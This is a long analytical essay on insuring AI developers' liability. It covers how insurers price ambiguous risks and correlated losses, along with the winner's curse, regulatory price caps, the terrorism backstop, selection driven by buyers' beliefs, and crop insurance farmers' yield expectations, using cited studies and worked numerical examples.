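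Developers also have less reason than households to pay extra to avoid risk. The homeowner in the example would buy subsidised cover even if they put the chance of a flood at half the programme's estimate. A very large developer, by contrast, may turn down cover even when it agrees with the insurer about the risk. Large developers could therefore judge their risks much better than homeowners do and still buy less insurance.

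## How insurers price a probability they are unsure of

Private insurers, unlike the federal flood insurance programme, set their own prices. An insurer may charge a high price even when it thinks a loss is unlikely, to cover ambiguity (uncertainty about the probability itself) and the capital it would need if its estimate proved too low.

### What insurers charge for uncertainty

In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) asked US insurance professionals to price imaginary risks. For some risks, they told respondents that all experts agreed on the probability. For others, they gave the same best estimate but said that experts disagreed widely about it.

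Underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price, considered a company whose underground tank of toxic chemicals might leak. A leak had a 1% chance of happening and would cost $1 million, so expected claims were $10,000. Other scenarios used the same figures for an earthquake and an unnamed risk. In some versions, the size of the loss was also uncertain, with $1 million as the best estimate. The table shows prices calculated from the average cover that underwriters offered per dollar of premium.

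| Scenario | Probability and loss known | Only probability ambiguous | Only loss uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed risk | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Ambiguity about the probability raised the price by 54% for the tank and 19% for the earthquake. Even when underwriters knew both the probability and the size of the loss, they quoted prices much higher than expected claims, although the instructions told them to leave out expenses and profit. They may have been thinking about the other risks their companies already carried.

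Reinsurers priced a scenario closer to AI liability, a defective batch of products with a 0.5% chance of a loss. They asked for premiums of about 1.7 times expected claims when they knew the probability and the loss, 2.9 times when only the probability was ambiguous, and 3.4 times when both were uncertain. These answers are only a rough guide, because just 9% of the reinsurers replied, and those who did set premiums below expected claims for an unnamed risk with known odds.

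In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably sell cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact or could not tell how good their information was. An AI developer that keeps its safety tests secret may therefore get no offer, while one that shares them but disputes what they mean may get an expensive one.

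Actuaries, who estimate expected claims, often handled ambiguity with a simple multiplier. One calculated the expected loss from a 35% chance of a $100,000 claim and raised it by 25%, explaining the increase only with the note "Conf factor". An underwriter may then add a margin for the same doubt without knowing the actuary already has, and the reinsurer may add another. Three margins of 25% would nearly double the price. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries tell underwriters about their adjustments.

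### Experts who contradict each other

Two experts might agree that a probability lies between 0.5% and 2%, or one might estimate 0.5% and the other 2%. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether insurers price these situations differently. They asked 80 US insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, to imagine covering 1,000 homes against a fire, flood or hurricane that would cost $100,000 per damaged home. Two modelling firms supplied the probabilities. The table gives the average yearly premium per home, using geometric means to limit the influence of very high answers.

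| Hazard | Both firms estimate 1% | Both give a range of 0.5% to 2% | One estimates 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Overall, an agreed range raised the premium by 25% and contradictory estimates raised it by 30%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Contradictory estimates led to higher premiums than an agreed range for floods and hurricanes and lower premiums for fires, but only the fire result was statistically significant.

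The 25% increase is weaker evidence of a dislike of ambiguity than it seems. The midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that averaged the two and did not mind ambiguity would also charge 25% more than at 1%. Cabantous and colleagues check for this, but they calculate expected claims at the midpoint as $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, insurers still added more to expected claims when the probability was ambiguous. They added an average of about $857 when the firms agreed on the range and $823 when the firms contradicted each other, compared with $632 when both firms estimated 1%.

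Experts can also damage their reputation by contradicting each other. In the fire scenario, every insurer thought the modelling firms were competent when both estimated 1%, but only 60% thought so when the firms contradicted each other. Insurers have long records of house fires and expect experts to agree about them. For hurricanes, contradicting each other barely affected the firms' reputation, and about half of the insurers found it unusual for both firms to give the same figure. AI liability is more like hurricanes, since few people would expect experts on it to agree.

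### Capital for the worst credible estimate

An insurer that cares only about its average profit may still charge for ambiguity if it has to guard against bankruptcy. European Union rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough capital to keep the chance of ruin within a year to at most 0.5%. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, study an insurer that has several credible estimates of a risk and must meet such a standard under every one of them, including the most pessimistic. The premium is then

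*P* = *L* + *y* × (*Z*₂ − *Z*₁),

where *L* is expected claims averaged over the estimates, *y* is the yearly cost of each dollar of capital, and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the capital the insurer needs before and after it sells the policy. One pessimistic estimate among many has little effect on *L* but can determine *Z*₂ by itself.

Suppose a new insurer with no other customers considers covering the $1 billion judgment against an AI developer. It has ten models of the risk and trusts them equally. Nine put the probability of the judgment at 0.2% and one puts it at 2.2%, so the average is 0.4% and expected claims are $4 million. If the insurer relied on the average, the probability would fall below the 0.5% standard, and the insurer could charge a premium of $4 million without holding any capital against the judgment. To meet the standard under the tenth model as well, it needs to hold the full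 $1 billion in capital. If capital costs 10% a year, the premium is $104 million, made up of $100 million for capital and $4 million for expected claims.

The developer in the earlier examples puts the probability at 0.5% and will pay at most $7.5 million, so it would refuse this offer even though the insurer's best estimate of the probability is lower. An established insurer could probably charge much less, because the capital it already holds against hurricanes and other losses could also cover this one.

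Real insurers also face conflicting models. Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, many relied on claims from the previous two decades, an unusually quiet period for Atlantic hurricanes, and several failed after the storm. Insurers then turned to catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible disasters, and modelling firms now build similar ones for cyberattacks. But different models can produce very different estimates. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) cites estimates of between $54 billion and $151 billion for the insured losses from a Florida hurricane severe enough to be expected only once in 250 years.

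Dietz and Niehörster applied a later version of the theory to about five million Florida homes, using 15 models of hurricane activity. In this version, the insurer sets its capital between what the most optimistic and the most pessimistic models require. An insurer that gave the two equal weight would charge $11.3 billion a year, with $3.8 billion for expected claims and $7.5 billion for capital. An insurer that held as much capital as the most pessimistic model requires would charge $13.6 billion.

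The premium depends heavily on which models the insurer considers credible. Removing the most pessimistic one reduced the equal-weight premium from $11.3 billion to $10.1 billion. Experts' estimates for AI differ far more than these hurricane models do, so the price could largely depend on which experts the insurer takes seriously. We do not know how much weight real insurers give to the worst case. Many average their models, which produced a lower premium than equal weighting in the Florida example.

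### One flaw and thousands of claims

Insurers usually need little capital per customer because their customers' losses are mostly independent. A house fire in one city does not make a fire in another more likely, so an insurer's total losses are fairly predictable. AI losses may be less independent, since thousands of businesses can use the same model and a single flaw could harm all of them.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 2% chance of a $1 million loss. The table compares independent losses with losses that all come from one flaw. It uses the 0.5% standard and a 10% cost of capital, and leaves out the insurer's other business.

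| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $20 million | $20 million |
| Capital needed | $32 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of capital | $3.2 million | $100 million |
| Premium per business | $23,200 | $120,000 |

When all customers use the same flawed model, the cost of capital is five times expected claims. Adding customers does not lower this ratio, because a second thousand businesses using the same model would double the capital the insurer needs. If losses were independent, the capital needed per customer would fall with each one added.

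Actuaries surveyed by Kunreuther and colleagues reacted strongly when a risk was both shared and ambiguous. They priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a component that would cost $100 to repair. With a 1% chance of failure, expected claims were $1 per computer. The median prices were as follows.

| | Probability known | Probability ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $1.05 | $2.00 |
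| All fail together or none do | $1.22 | $11.11 |

Ambiguity nearly doubled the price for independent failures and multiplied it by nine for a shared defect. Uncertainty about the failure rate can explain the first increase because it makes the total loss less predictable, even when failures are independent. If the true rate is 3% instead of 1%, it is 3% for every computer. That effect on predictability does not explain the second increase, because with a shared defect the insurer faces a single all-or-nothing loss whether or not the rate is known. Aversion to ambiguity is the more likely reason, although only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version.

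Capital is a large part of the price of disaster cover, so premiums can also rise when investors demand a higher return for taking the risk. Keys and Mulder (2024) studied more than 74 million US home insurance premiums from 2014 to 2024 and found that the effect of disaster risk on premiums had doubled. A change in how global capital markets price catastrophes accelerated this increase. A developer's premium could likewise rise after a bad hurricane season, even if there were no news about AI.

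Insurers could avoid part of the problem by collecting money after a loss. Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003) argue in *Ambiguity and the Insurance of Catastrophic Losses* that ambiguity makes it hard to set a premium in advance but does not prevent people from sharing losses whose size is known. If a disaster hits one of ten insurers covered by the same reinsurer, the reinsurer can charge the other nine extra to compensate the one that was hit. This reduces the reinsurer's worst possible loss, so it can offer cover more cheaply.

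Like a mutual of AI developers, this arrangement fails if everyone suffers the loss at once. But a flaw in one developer's AI model would probably harm only the businesses that use that model, so insurers with different mixes of customers could still help one another.

### The winner's curse

When several insurers compete for a customer, they face the winner's curse, because the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk usually wins and that estimate is probably too low.

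Suppose the true annual probability of the $1 billion judgment is 2%, and five insurers estimate it at 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. If each adds a loading of 30%, the insurer with the lowest estimate offers the lowest premium, $13 million, and wins the business. Its expected claims are $20 million a year, so it loses an average of $7 million a year before expenses.

An insurer that understands this will raise its price to compensate. If the lowest of five estimates is typically half the true probability, each insurer should double its estimate before setting a price. The most optimistic insurer then quotes $26 million, which is enough to cover its claims and loading. But the insurer with the correct 2% estimate quotes $52 million, and the developer may wrongly conclude that this insurer estimates the risk at 4%. The correction should be larger when more insurers compete or their estimates differ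 more, so it could be substantial for AI and tiny for car accidents.

Small insurers may be more willing to cover a risk whose probability is uncertain. *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated insurers that could choose how cautiously to treat ambiguity. When the insurers differed in size, the small ones priced more aggressively to compete with the large ones. When the simulation included the system at Lloyd's of London, in which a lead insurer sets the terms and others take shares of the same risk, insurers were more cautious and fewer went bankrupt. These results depend on the rules of the simulation, but sharing also makes sense as a defence against the winner's curse, because an insurer that sets the price too low bears only part of the loss.

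The curse is worse for an insurer whose rivals have better information. In a neighbourhood where half the homes have expected wildfire claims of $1,000 a year and the other half $5,000, an insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge everyone the average, $3,000. A better-informed rival can charge slightly less than $3,000 for the safe homes and decline to cover the dangerous ones. The first insurer then gets only the dangerous homes and loses an average of $2,000 a year on each. If it raises its price to $5,000 to break even, the rival can raise its price for the safe homes to almost $5,000.

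Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, found a similar pattern in California. They used regulatory filings to work out what several large insurers would charge for individual homes, then compared these prices with detailed estimates of each home's wildfire risk. The prices of the insurer with the most detailed information rose in line with the risk. Insurers with cruder information charged relatively high prices in dangerous areas or did not sell there at all. They also calculated that, in a simple model of competition, a poorly informed insurer would attract homes with substantially higher expected losses than other homes it could not distinguish from them.

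Ambiguity aversion and expensive capital could also make insurers charge more in dangerous areas. Boomhower and colleagues think these factors explain the differences between companies less well, because the insurers had similar credit ratings and similar ratios of claims to premiums.

Better information is expensive, and it is worth more to an insurer with more customers. In one theoretical model, sometimes only the largest insurer buys it, and the others raise their prices or leave the market. The same could happen in AI insurance if only one or two insurers can afford to test AI models themselves. Some of the insurers now excluding AI losses may believe that better-informed rivals would take the safest customers.

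### When a regulator limits the price

A regulator can add a third estimate of the risk to those of the buyer and the insurer. Since voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988, home insurers in California have needed the state's approval to change their prices. For many years, the state also made them base the wildfire part of the price on average losses over at least the previous 20 years.

This method responds slowly when a risk is growing. Boomhower and colleagues cite California wildfire losses that averaged about $0.4 billion a year from 1999 to 2008 and almost $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2018. The average for the whole period is about $0.7 billion, so an insurer that expected losses to stay at the second decade's level would think the permitted price about 30% too low to cover its claims. A homeowner who agreed might be willing to pay more, but the insurer could not legally charge it,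 so the two might be unable to trade.

After severe fires in 2017 and 2018, insurers cancelled more policies in dangerous areas, and more homeowners turned to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort. Price limits and the winner's curse make each other worse. A poorly informed insurer has to charge more than the average risk seems to justify, so it reaches the limit sooner and has more reason to leave.

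In late 2024, California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, allowed insurers to use catastrophe models that estimate future wildfire losses. Insurers that use these models must commit to selling more policies in high-risk areas. By September 2026, ten insurers had requested price increases totalling $571 million under the new rules but had added only about 12,000 policies, according to *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes* (Balber, 2026). Balber's organisation, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, opposes the rules and puts the cost at $47,000 per new policy. This figure is misleading because existing customers also pay the higher prices, and some of them might otherwise have lost their cover.

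Still, the increase in cover seems small so far. *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports an analysis that found few new policies in high-risk areas. It also reports that the state's insurance department considers the return of insurers a sign that the rules are working. A free-market think tank agrees, according to *A free-market think-tank says California's insurance fix is working* (Sellers, 2026). The rules may not last long enough to settle the argument. Lara's successor, Jane Kim, will review them, according to *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026), and has also proposed state-run wildfire insurance.

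Allowing insurers to use their own estimates removes one obstacle, but they may still want a high price because capital is expensive or they fear the winner's curse. Homeowners may then refuse to pay it.

### Terrorism after 2001

Before September 11, 2001, most US commercial property insurers covered terrorism without naming it in their policies or charging separately for it. They had seen few large attacks in the United States and treated the risk as negligible. The September 11 attacks led to more than $30 billion in insurance claims. Within months, most reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and regulators in most states allowed insurers to exclude it.

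The attacks gave insurers a reason to raise their estimates, but they also showed how poor those estimates were. Doherty and Kleindorfer pointed out in January 2003 that terrorists are intelligent opponents who adapt to defences, so modelling firms could not simply reuse their methods for storms and earthquakes. Insurers were setting premiums with only a vague idea of expected losses. They also needed a lot of capital, because one attack could damage many insured buildings at once.

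Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who may decline it, and commits the government to paying part of very large losses. Under the terms in force from 2020, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. This commitment covers total losses of up to $100 billion a year.

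A backstop like this can lower prices without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums could lose $5 billion in one attack. If it had to hold capital for the whole loss at a cost of 10% a year, it would pay $500 million a year. With the backstop, it would lose the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $4.8 billion, or $1.16 billion, so its yearly capital cost would fall to $116 million.

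The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, so it does not need to estimate the probability of an attack before offering it. After an attack, it can recover some of its spending through a surcharge on commercial policies, much like the payments after a loss that Doherty and Kleindorfer recommend. But taxpayers bear a risk for which no one has paid a premium, and owners of likely targets may have less reason to protect them.

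AI liability could follow a similar course. Many older policies do not mention AI losses, and a single large loss could lead insurers and reinsurers to withdraw at the same time, just as developers begin to want more cover.

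## Who ends up insured

An insurer's profit depends on which customers accept its price. Selection is *adverse* when customers with higher true risk tend to buy more cover at a given price, and *advantageous* when those with lower true risk do. AI developers could produce either pattern, depending on what they believe about their own risk and whether they are right.

### When buyers know their own risk

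*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) gives the standard account of adverse selection. In its model, customers differ only in their probability of an accident. Each customer knows its own probability, but insurers know only the average. Each policy fixes both the premium and the amount of cover, so customers cannot buy as much cover as they like at one price.

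Suppose half of all developers face a 3% chance of the $1 billion loss and the other half face a 1% chance. Ignoring the loading, an insurer that sold every developer full cover for $20 million each would break even. But a rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price per dollar. The safe developers would switch, because the last dollars of cover are worth less to them than to the risky ones, who would stay. The first insurer would then collect $20 million from each remaining customer and pay out $30 million on average.

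Insurers therefore have to offer the safe developers a policy that the risky ones do not want. The risky developers get full cover for $30 million. The safe ones pay one cent per dollar of cover, a fair price for their risk, but insurers limit how much they can buy. If every developer is worth $2 billion and values an extra dollar twice as much when it has half the wealth, the limit is about $264 million. If insurers offered more cover at that price, the risky developers would pretend to be safe.

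The risky developers gain nothing from this arrangement, since they would get the same policy if there were no safe developers. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if the risky customers admitted they were risky, others would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

The market can also lack a stable outcome. If fewer than about one developer in nine were risky, the safe ones would rather buy the same larger policy as the risky ones than accept so little cover. An insurer could profit by selling that policy to both groups until a rival attracted the safe developers. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later found that a stable outcome always exists if customers can buy extra cover without disclosing it. Everyone buys the same basic policy, and the risky customers add to it until they have full cover. The riskiest customers hold the most insurance in both models.

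Customers do not need to know their risk exactly for this to happen. Rothschild and Stiglitz give the example of people who sometimes drink too much and know that drinking causes accidents, but do not know how much it raises their own risk. The analysis still works if estimates are right on average, so that people who estimate their risk at 3% have an average risk of 3%. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought this assumption reasonable and asked, "what is a more attractive alternative?" One alternative, suggested by the flood surveys, is that estimates are wrong even on average. Many owners' estimates in those surveys were far from the modelled risk.

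### When buyers only have beliefs

Suppose an insurer charges every developer $26 million to cover the $1 billion loss. As before, a developer will pay up to 50% more than its own expected loss. The table compares two developers who know their risk with two who misjudge it. The true risk averages 2% in each pair.

| Pair | Developer | Believed risk | True risk | Pays at most | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
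| Know their risk | Safe | 1% | 1% | $15 million | No |
| | Risky | 3% | 3% | $45 million | Yes |
| Misjudge their risk | Careful | 2% | 1% | $30 million | Yes |
| | Careless | 0.5% | 3% | $7.5 million | No |

When the developers know their risk, only the risky one buys insurance. The insurer collects $26 million and expects to pay $30 million in claims, so it expects to lose $4 million a year before expenses. It can cover the loss by raising the premium to $39 million, which the risky developer will still pay. The safe developer stays uninsured, although it would have paid $13 million, the premium for its own risk with a 30% loading.

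When the developers misjudge their risk, the insurer collects $26 million and expects to pay only $10 million. Competition might bring the premium down to $13 million, but the careless developer, which is the most likely to cause the loss, would still refuse cover and remain uninsured.

In both situations, an insurer that judged the industry by its own claims would get the risk wrong. The average loss rate for all developers is 2% a year, but the rate among the insurer's customers would be 3% if developers know their risk and 1% if they misjudge it. In the second case, the insurer might conclude from its few claims that AI is safer than it is.

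The careful developer overestimates its risk, as buyers of insurance often do. Spinnewijn (2016) shows that people who buy insurance tend to overestimate what it is worth to them, and people who don't buy tend to underestimate it. This can happen even if beliefs are right on average, because pessimism is one reason people buy. An earlier version, *Heterogeneity, Demand for Insurance and Adverse Selection* (2012), applied the idea to data on employers' health insurance. Differences in risk explained little of who bought cover. If mistaken beliefs explained half of the rest, adverse selection would cost about four times as much as standard estimates suggest.

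### Belief in precautions

The careless developer expects no loss and does little to prevent one. In *Insurance and Perceptions*, Spinnewijn works out when these two traits occur together. The model has two customers who would face the same risk if they took the same care. They differ only in their beliefs, and the insurer can see neither their beliefs nor their level of care.

A more optimistic customer, one that expects a lower probability of loss after choosing its own level of care, never buys more cover than a more pessimistic one. The pessimist will pay more for each extra dollar of cover, so if a larger policy is worth the extra premium to the optimist, the pessimist will choose it too. An insurer that wants the two to choose different policies must therefore design the larger one for the pessimist. This holds whether or not insurers compete.

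Whether the better-insured customer is also the riskier one depends on how much care each takes. Customers have more reason to be careful when they have less cover, because they have more to lose, and when they believe precautions work. If the optimist, who has less cover, also has more faith in precautions than the pessimist, it has both reasons to be careful and is the safer customer. If it has less faith in precautions, the two influences conflict, and the optimist is the riskier customer if its faith is low enough.

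A safety programme that costs $5 million a year can produce either result. Suppose it cuts the true chance of the $1 billion loss from 3% to 1%. The careful developer believes the programme cuts the chance from 4% to 2%, so it expects to avoid $20 million a year in losses and runs the programme. The careless developer believes the programme cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.4%, which would save only $1 million a year, so it doesn't run it. These beliefs lead to the advantageous selection in the table.

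Suppose a confident developer believes the programme cuts the chance from 3% to 0.5%, while a sceptical one believes it cuts the chance only to 2.8%. The confident developer runs the programme and refuses insurance, because it will pay at most $7.5 million for cover. The sceptical developer skips the programme and buys insurance. The insurer therefore covers the developer with a 3% risk and not the one with a 1% risk, just as when developers know their risk, even though neither developer knows better than the insurer how well the programme works.

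The careful developer would have no financial reason to continue the programme if its policy covered the whole loss. If it had to pay the first $300 million itself, it would expect the programme to save it $6 million a year, slightly more than the programme costs.

Spinnewijn suggests this may happen in car insurance, because young drivers tend to underestimate both their risk of an accident and the value of safe driving. This could explain why some studies find no significant link between how much cover drivers have and how many accidents they cause, but Spinnewijn had no direct evidence that these beliefs were responsible.

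Differences in taste for risk can also lead to advantageous selection. *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001) models a market in which risk-tolerant people take few precautions and are reluctant to insure, while cautious people take precautions and buy insurance. The cautious customers keep premiums low, which attracts some of the risk-tolerant people. A tax on insurance can drive those risk-tolerant customers out, leaving some people better off and nobody worse off.

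Risk aversion leads customers to take more care and buy more cover, whereas pessimism can lead them to buy more cover but take less care. Risk aversion also explains less about who is insured when prices are fair, because even a mildly risk-averse customer should then accept full cover. De Meza and Webb's argument relies on administrative costs, which raise the price of insurance above the fair level. For the largest AI developers, beliefs probably matter more than risk aversion, since companies that size have little reason to pay extra to avoid a $1 billion loss.

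### What competing insurers and a monopolist look for

Competition pushes the premium for each policy towards the insurer's cost of covering its buyers. Suppose two developers both have a true risk of 1%, but one believes its risk is 3% and the other believes 1.5%. The first would pay up to $45 million for insurance and the second up to $22.5 million, but competition would bring the premium for both down to about $13 million. Insurers would have no reason to tell these developers apart, because they cost the same to cover.

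Competing insurers need to separate customers who take different amounts of care. The careful customer's policy is cheaper, so the careless customer wants it too. If the careless customer is the more pessimistic of the two, insurers can deter it by offering less cover at the low price, as Rothschild and Stiglitz describe. If it is the more optimistic, insurers can instead require more cover than the careful customer would otherwise choose, because the optimist won't pay for so much. Under competition, beliefs about precautions therefore determine which customers insurers try to separate.

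A monopolist gives more weight to what each customer is willing to pay. It could sell to both developers with a 1% risk for $22.5 million each and earn $25 million after expected claims, but it would earn $35 million by selling only to the pessimist for $45 million. If it offered each developer full cover at that developer's maximum price, the pessimist would buy the cheaper policy meant for the optimist. The monopolist may therefore offer the optimist a policy with too little cover to tempt the pessimist, or no policy at all.

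It seems possible that only one or two insurers can afford to test AI models, and if so, the market may look more like a monopoly for some years. The most worried developers would then pay far more in premiums than their claims cost, and optimistic developers would have little cover even if they were just as risky.

### A test with cancer insurance

Researchers seldom have data on what people believe about a risk, what they believe about precautions and how much insurance they want. Riddel and Hales (2018), in *Risk Misperceptions and Selection in Insurance Markets*, collected all three in an online survey of 474 American adults. They asked each person to estimate their chances of getting colon cancer, bladder cancer, and either breast or prostate cancer, and how much various habits raised or lowered the risk. They compared the answers with the Harvard Cancer Risk Index, which estimates a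 person's risk from their characteristics and behaviour.

The survey also asked whether people would pay a stated premium for insurance that covered all their cancer treatment. Nobody bought a policy, so there were no claims to study. Riddel and Hales instead used people's prevention efforts, assuming that those who did more would have lower treatment costs. A belief that increased both prevention and willingness to pay for insurance would therefore lead to advantageous selection.

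Both baseline and control optimism affected selection, while risk aversion and cognitive ability had little effect. On balance, selection was advantageous. People whose mistaken beliefs made them want extra insurance were likely to have lower treatment costs. Hales (2015), an earlier thesis with nearly the same title, reported that only 23% of subjects would buy a fairly priced policy that matched their true risk, and that 94% of these people also overinvested in prevention.

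In a companion paper, *Predicting Cancer‐Prevention Behavior* (2018), Riddel and Hales found that baseline optimists took fewer precautions and had more risky habits, so they resemble the careless developer more than the confident one. But the way the survey measured optimism may exaggerate this pattern. The Harvard index assigns a higher risk to people with bad habits, so a smoker who gives the same risk estimate as a non-smoker counts as more optimistic.

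The survey is the most direct test of Spinnewijn's theory so far, and it shows that advantageous selection from beliefs is plausible. But it is weak evidence about companies, because they know more about their products than most people know about their chance of cancer.

### Which pattern fits AI developers

Writers on AI insurance tend to assume that buyers know their risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) warns that if everyone pays the same price, high-risk users of AI agents will buy high limits and low-risk users will leave. Trout and colleagues also think the danger of adverse selection is high by default, because insurers know much less than their customers. They expect responsible companies to decline cover because they correctly judge that it is too expensive for them.

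AI developers differ in ways that are hard for an insurer to see. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models of similar age and ability. The results varied greatly, apparently because some models had much better safeguards. A developer knows which safeguards it has installed and how its tests turned out.

A developer's private knowledge probably matters most for frequent, small losses. A company whose chatbot makes hundreds of costly mistakes a month can count them, and it will know before its insurer does if the number is rising. Test results are much less useful for predicting rare, large losses, so opinion probably matters more there, and even a well-informed developer can misjudge the chance of a $1 billion judgment.

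Developers' opinions about risk could lead to either kind of selection. A developer that thinks its model is harmless will buy little cover and spend little on safety, while one that fears AI in general but trusts its own safety work may also buy little cover but spend a great deal on safety. Some leading developers seem closer to the second. Trout notes that overconfident people often go without insurance while anxious people buy it, but considers it unclear whether companies behave the same way.

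Whether better testing would help depends on the reason for the selection. Suppose an insurer could measure each developer's true risk and charged $13 million for a 1% risk and $39 million for a 3% risk. Developers who know their risk would all buy, because the safe one will pay up to $15 million and the risky one up to $45 million. The careless developer would refuse, since its premium would rise from $26 million to $39 million. The confident developer would refuse even the $13 million policy. Testing would bring these two into the market only if the results changed their minds about their own risk.

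Spinnewijn recommends combining insurance records with data on buyers' beliefs about their risk and how much they can control it. For AI, researchers could ask companies to estimate the probability of a defined loss in the coming year, both at their present safety spending and at twice that amount. The researchers would also need a record of the offers each company refused and independent test results from before the cover began. Otherwise, they could attribute to adverse selection the effects of *moral hazard*, the fall in care when someone else pays for the loss.

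The table shows what such data should look like under each explanation.

| Evidence | Developers know their risk | Careless developers are the optimists | Careful developers are the optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results of insured developers, compared with uninsured ones | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Average claims per customer after a price increase | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Response of a safe developer to a price based on its true risk | Buys | Buys | May still refuse |

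Developers' large losses are too rare to show which explanation is right, but far more businesses use AI than develop it. If 5% of 1,000 insured businesses and 8% of 1,000 uninsured ones had an incident in the same year, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The shared incident database that Trout and colleagues propose could supply some of this evidence if it also included uninsured businesses. Researchers would also have to separate businesses that chose to buy cover from those whose clients required it, because a company that buys only to win a contract reveals little about what it believes.

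## Crop insurance and what farmers expect to harvest

A farmer who has grown corn for 20 years has 20 harvests from which to judge their own risk. The guarantee in a US crop policy depends on records of past harvests, so researchers can ask farmers what they expect to harvest and compare the answers with those records. Crop insurance is therefore useful for testing whether the farmers who buy it are those at greatest risk or only those who believe they are.

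### How a yield policy works

The US government has offered insurance against most causes of crop loss since 1939. Private companies now sell the policies, but the government sets the premiums and pays part of them. By law, the full premium should match expected claims as closely as practicable.

A yield policy is based on the farm's average harvest per acre, usually over the last ten years. The farmer chooses a share of that average to insure. Suppose the average is 140 bushels an acre, the farmer chooses 75%, and the insured price is $4 a bushel. The guarantee is then 105 bushels an acre, worth $420. If the farmer harvests only 80 bushels an acre, the insurer pays for the missing 25, or $100 an acre. At a premium rate of 4%, the cover costs $16.80 an acre, and with a 55% subsidy the farmer pays $7.56. Most farmers now buy policies that also protect against falling prices, but these use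 the same yield history.

For many years, average yield was the only fact about an individual farm that affected its premium. Two farms in the same county with the same average paid the same rate, even if one had steady harvests and the other had frequent failures.

The average is also an imperfect guide to the next harvest. Yields tend to rise as seeds and methods improve, so a ten-year average is about five years out of date. If a farmer expects 125 bushels but has an average of 105, 65% coverage guarantees 68 bushels, or 55% of the expected harvest. Since 2012, Illinois farmers have been able to buy an adjustment for this trend. IL Corn's *Farmers Net $12.70 Per Acre on Crop Insurance Endorsement* (2022), from the growers' group that sponsored the adjustment, reports a University of Illinois estimate of its net value per year. In riskier areas, the rules can instead raise the average by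 letting farmers replace very poor years in their records. Adhikari, Knight and Belasco (2013) report that about 62% of insured units of Texas cotton used such replacements in 2008, compared with 15% for Illinois corn.

### What farmers believe about their yields

Farmers' answers depend on how researchers ask. For *Farmers' Subjective Perceptions of Yield and Yield Risk* (2006), Egelkraut, Sherrick and colleagues surveyed 111 Illinois corn farmers at three meetings in late 2001. When asked to compare their farms with a typical farm in their county, 44% said their average yield was higher and 13% said it was lower. 44% also thought their yields were more stable, while 15% thought them more variable.

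The farmers then stated their average yield in a typical year. Their answers averaged 152.6 bushels an acre, compared with 145.0 for their counties. But when they assigned probabilities to ten ranges of yield, the implied average was 144.1 bushels, which was not optimistic. Most of the farms were large, but if they really outperformed their neighbours, the probability answers should have shown that too.

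A small difference in expected yield can greatly change what insurance seems to be worth. The table shows the expected payment from a guarantee of 108 bushels at $4 a bushel, assuming yields are normally distributed. The standard deviation measures how widely yields vary from year to year.

| Expected yield | Standard deviation | Expected payment per acre |
|---|---|---|
| 144.1 bushels | 19.4 bushels | $0.96 |
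| 152.6 bushels | 19.4 bushels | $0.29 |
| 144.1 bushels | 25.0 bushels | $3.35 |

Expecting 6% more corn reduces the value of the cover by 70%, and underestimating the variation can reduce it by about as much. The Illinois farmers' answers implied a variation of 19.4 bushels, as the table shows. This equals the variation in county averages from 1972 to 2001, but a single farm should vary more than its county, where good and bad harvests partly cancel out. The farmers therefore seem overconfident, although they may simply have relied on recent experience. Illinois had had no statewide drought since 1988, and county yields after that year varied by only 16.3 bushels.

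Data from Kentucky allow a better comparison because they include each farm's own records. Pease (1992), in *A Comparison of Subjective and Historical Crop Yield Probability Distributions*, studied 90 grain farms with an average of 17 years of data. Before the 1987 planting, some farmers stated the yields that matched given probabilities, while others scored how likely each range of yields was relative to the most likely range. The two methods gave similar results. Farmers expected about two bushels an acre less corn than their records predicted, but about 5% more soybeans. If past yields were a good guide, farmers gave too little weight to very bad harvests of both crops.

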